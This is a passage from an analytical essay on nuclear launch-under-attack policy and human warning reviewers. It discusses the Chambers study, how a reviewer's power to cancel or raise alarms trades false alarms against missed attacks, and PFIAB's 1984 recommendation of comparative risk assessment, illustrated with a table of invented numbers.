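An enemy who knew that a reviewer could delay a launch might hope that the reviewer would hesitate too long, or might design a deception to cause that hesitation. Chambers and colleagues argue that the ability to launch quickly helps deter an attack, because an attacker cannot be confident of destroying the missiles in their silos.

A few minutes' delay probably makes little difference for the United States. Chambers and colleagues themselves write that Russia almost certainly could not destroy a large part of the American nuclear force unless it became much better at finding submarines. The president can also already choose to wait, so an attacker can't be sure of an immediate launch. The objection is more serious for a country that keeps most of its weapons in silos and few at sea.

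A government could go further and give up launch under attack. The Congressional Research Service sets out the argument that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Those who want to keep the option reply that the president is already free to wait. That's true, but critics worry that a frightened president with a few minutes left won't.

Chambers and colleagues consider a mistaken launch extremely unlikely, and point out that officers have recognised every past false alarm before it reached a presidential decision. This is reassuring, but the record of near misses is too short to rule out a dangerous failure rate. They also object that if missiles took hours or days to prepare, both sides might race to prepare them in a crisis, and crews would get less practice.

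These last two objections apply to physically disabling the missiles, but a government could instead keep its missiles ready and forbid only a launch before the first warheads land. Chambers and colleagues object that enemies would probably learn of such a rule, which would weaken deterrence. Their study drew on 33 interviews, a workshop and two exercises, but they acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. Nobody has measured how much the option of launching before the first warheads land adds to deterrence.

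Chambers and colleagues would keep the option to launch under attack. They think the cheapest way to reduce the risk of a mistake is to improve the decision-making process and train the president's senior advisers for it. They also recommend making forces and communications more likely to survive an attack, for example by preparing to send more submarines to sea in a crisis. This raises the threshold for launching because less would be lost by waiting, and it works whether or not the government keeps the option to launch under attack.

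### Reviewers who can raise an alarm

A reviewer who can only cancel alarms will reduce false alarms and increase missed attacks. Suppose a sensor misses 1 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while the reviewer, judging independently, is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The reviewer then cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000 but raises missed attacks from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

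Letting the reviewer raise alarms as well doesn't solve the problem if his alarms have the same consequences as the machine's. A reviewer with full power to cancel and raise alarms replaces the machine, and he would miss 10 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in ten.

It makes more sense for cancelling an alarm to stop an irreversible step, and for raising one to start a second look or a minor precaution. An unnecessary second look might take a few analysts an afternoon, so the threshold for starting one can be very low.

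A person's power to raise alarms is mainly useful for strategic assessments. A duty officer can hardly notice a missile that the satellites and radars have missed, although he can report that a sensor has gone silent unexpectedly. But an analyst who has followed a country for years may well notice preparations that a model does not include.

The American warning staff had some of this power in June 1984, but their list of Soviet preparations reached President Reagan only because the CIA's director sent it. PFIAB found that most warning officers were not trained specialists on the Soviet Union. They tended to come from the military on two-year postings, and they often lost disputes with the regional analysts. Some people in the agencies thought the posting did little for a career. Reviewers in that position are unlikely to change an assessment, even if they have the formal power to do so.

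### Weighing each reading of the evidence

A reviewer sometimes has options other than confirming or cancelling a warning. After studying the American mistakes of 1984, PFIAB recommended a "comparative risk assessment" for questions on which the country's survival might depend. This means weighing each plausible reading of the evidence by both its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it.

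PFIAB suggested three readings of the Soviet behaviour. The table adds invented numbers to show how the method might work.

| Reading | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American build-up and divide the allies | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A power struggle, or an attempt to shift blame for the economy | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |

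Real fear is the least likely reading here, but the expected harm from ignoring it is more than ten times that from ignoring either of the others. A government that wrongly dismissed it might hold a provocative exercise or move its forces in a way that looked like preparation for an attack. PFIAB thought the opposite mistake was much less dangerous, because a government that mistook propaganda for real fear would probably not do anything that raised the risk of war.

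This argument is persuasive for the United States in 1984, because the suitable precautions had only small downsides. If making an exercise less provocative does one unit of harm, and failing to do so when the fear is real does 50, then changing the exercise is justified when the probability that the fear is real exceeds about 2 per cent. An analyst who thought the fear was probably propaganda could still recommend the change.

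But the method could be dangerous in other hands. A KGB analyst in 1983 might have given the hypothesis of an American first strike a probability of 5 per cent and judged the harm of wrongly rejecting it to be enormous, which would have put it at the top of his list. That ranking would justify looking for more evidence or protecting the leaders, but not a pre-emptive attack. With the Soviet numbers used earlier, a launch would be justified only if the probability were above 57 per cent. The two weights don't include the harm of acting wrongly, so analysts need to work out a separate threshold for each action they propose.

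PFIAB also wanted estimates to list future events that would change their conclusions, an idea from a CIA review panel's study of December 1983. A reviewer could later check whether any of those events had happened. But the board expected estimates to improve only if policymakers insisted on it and refused "to accept anything less".
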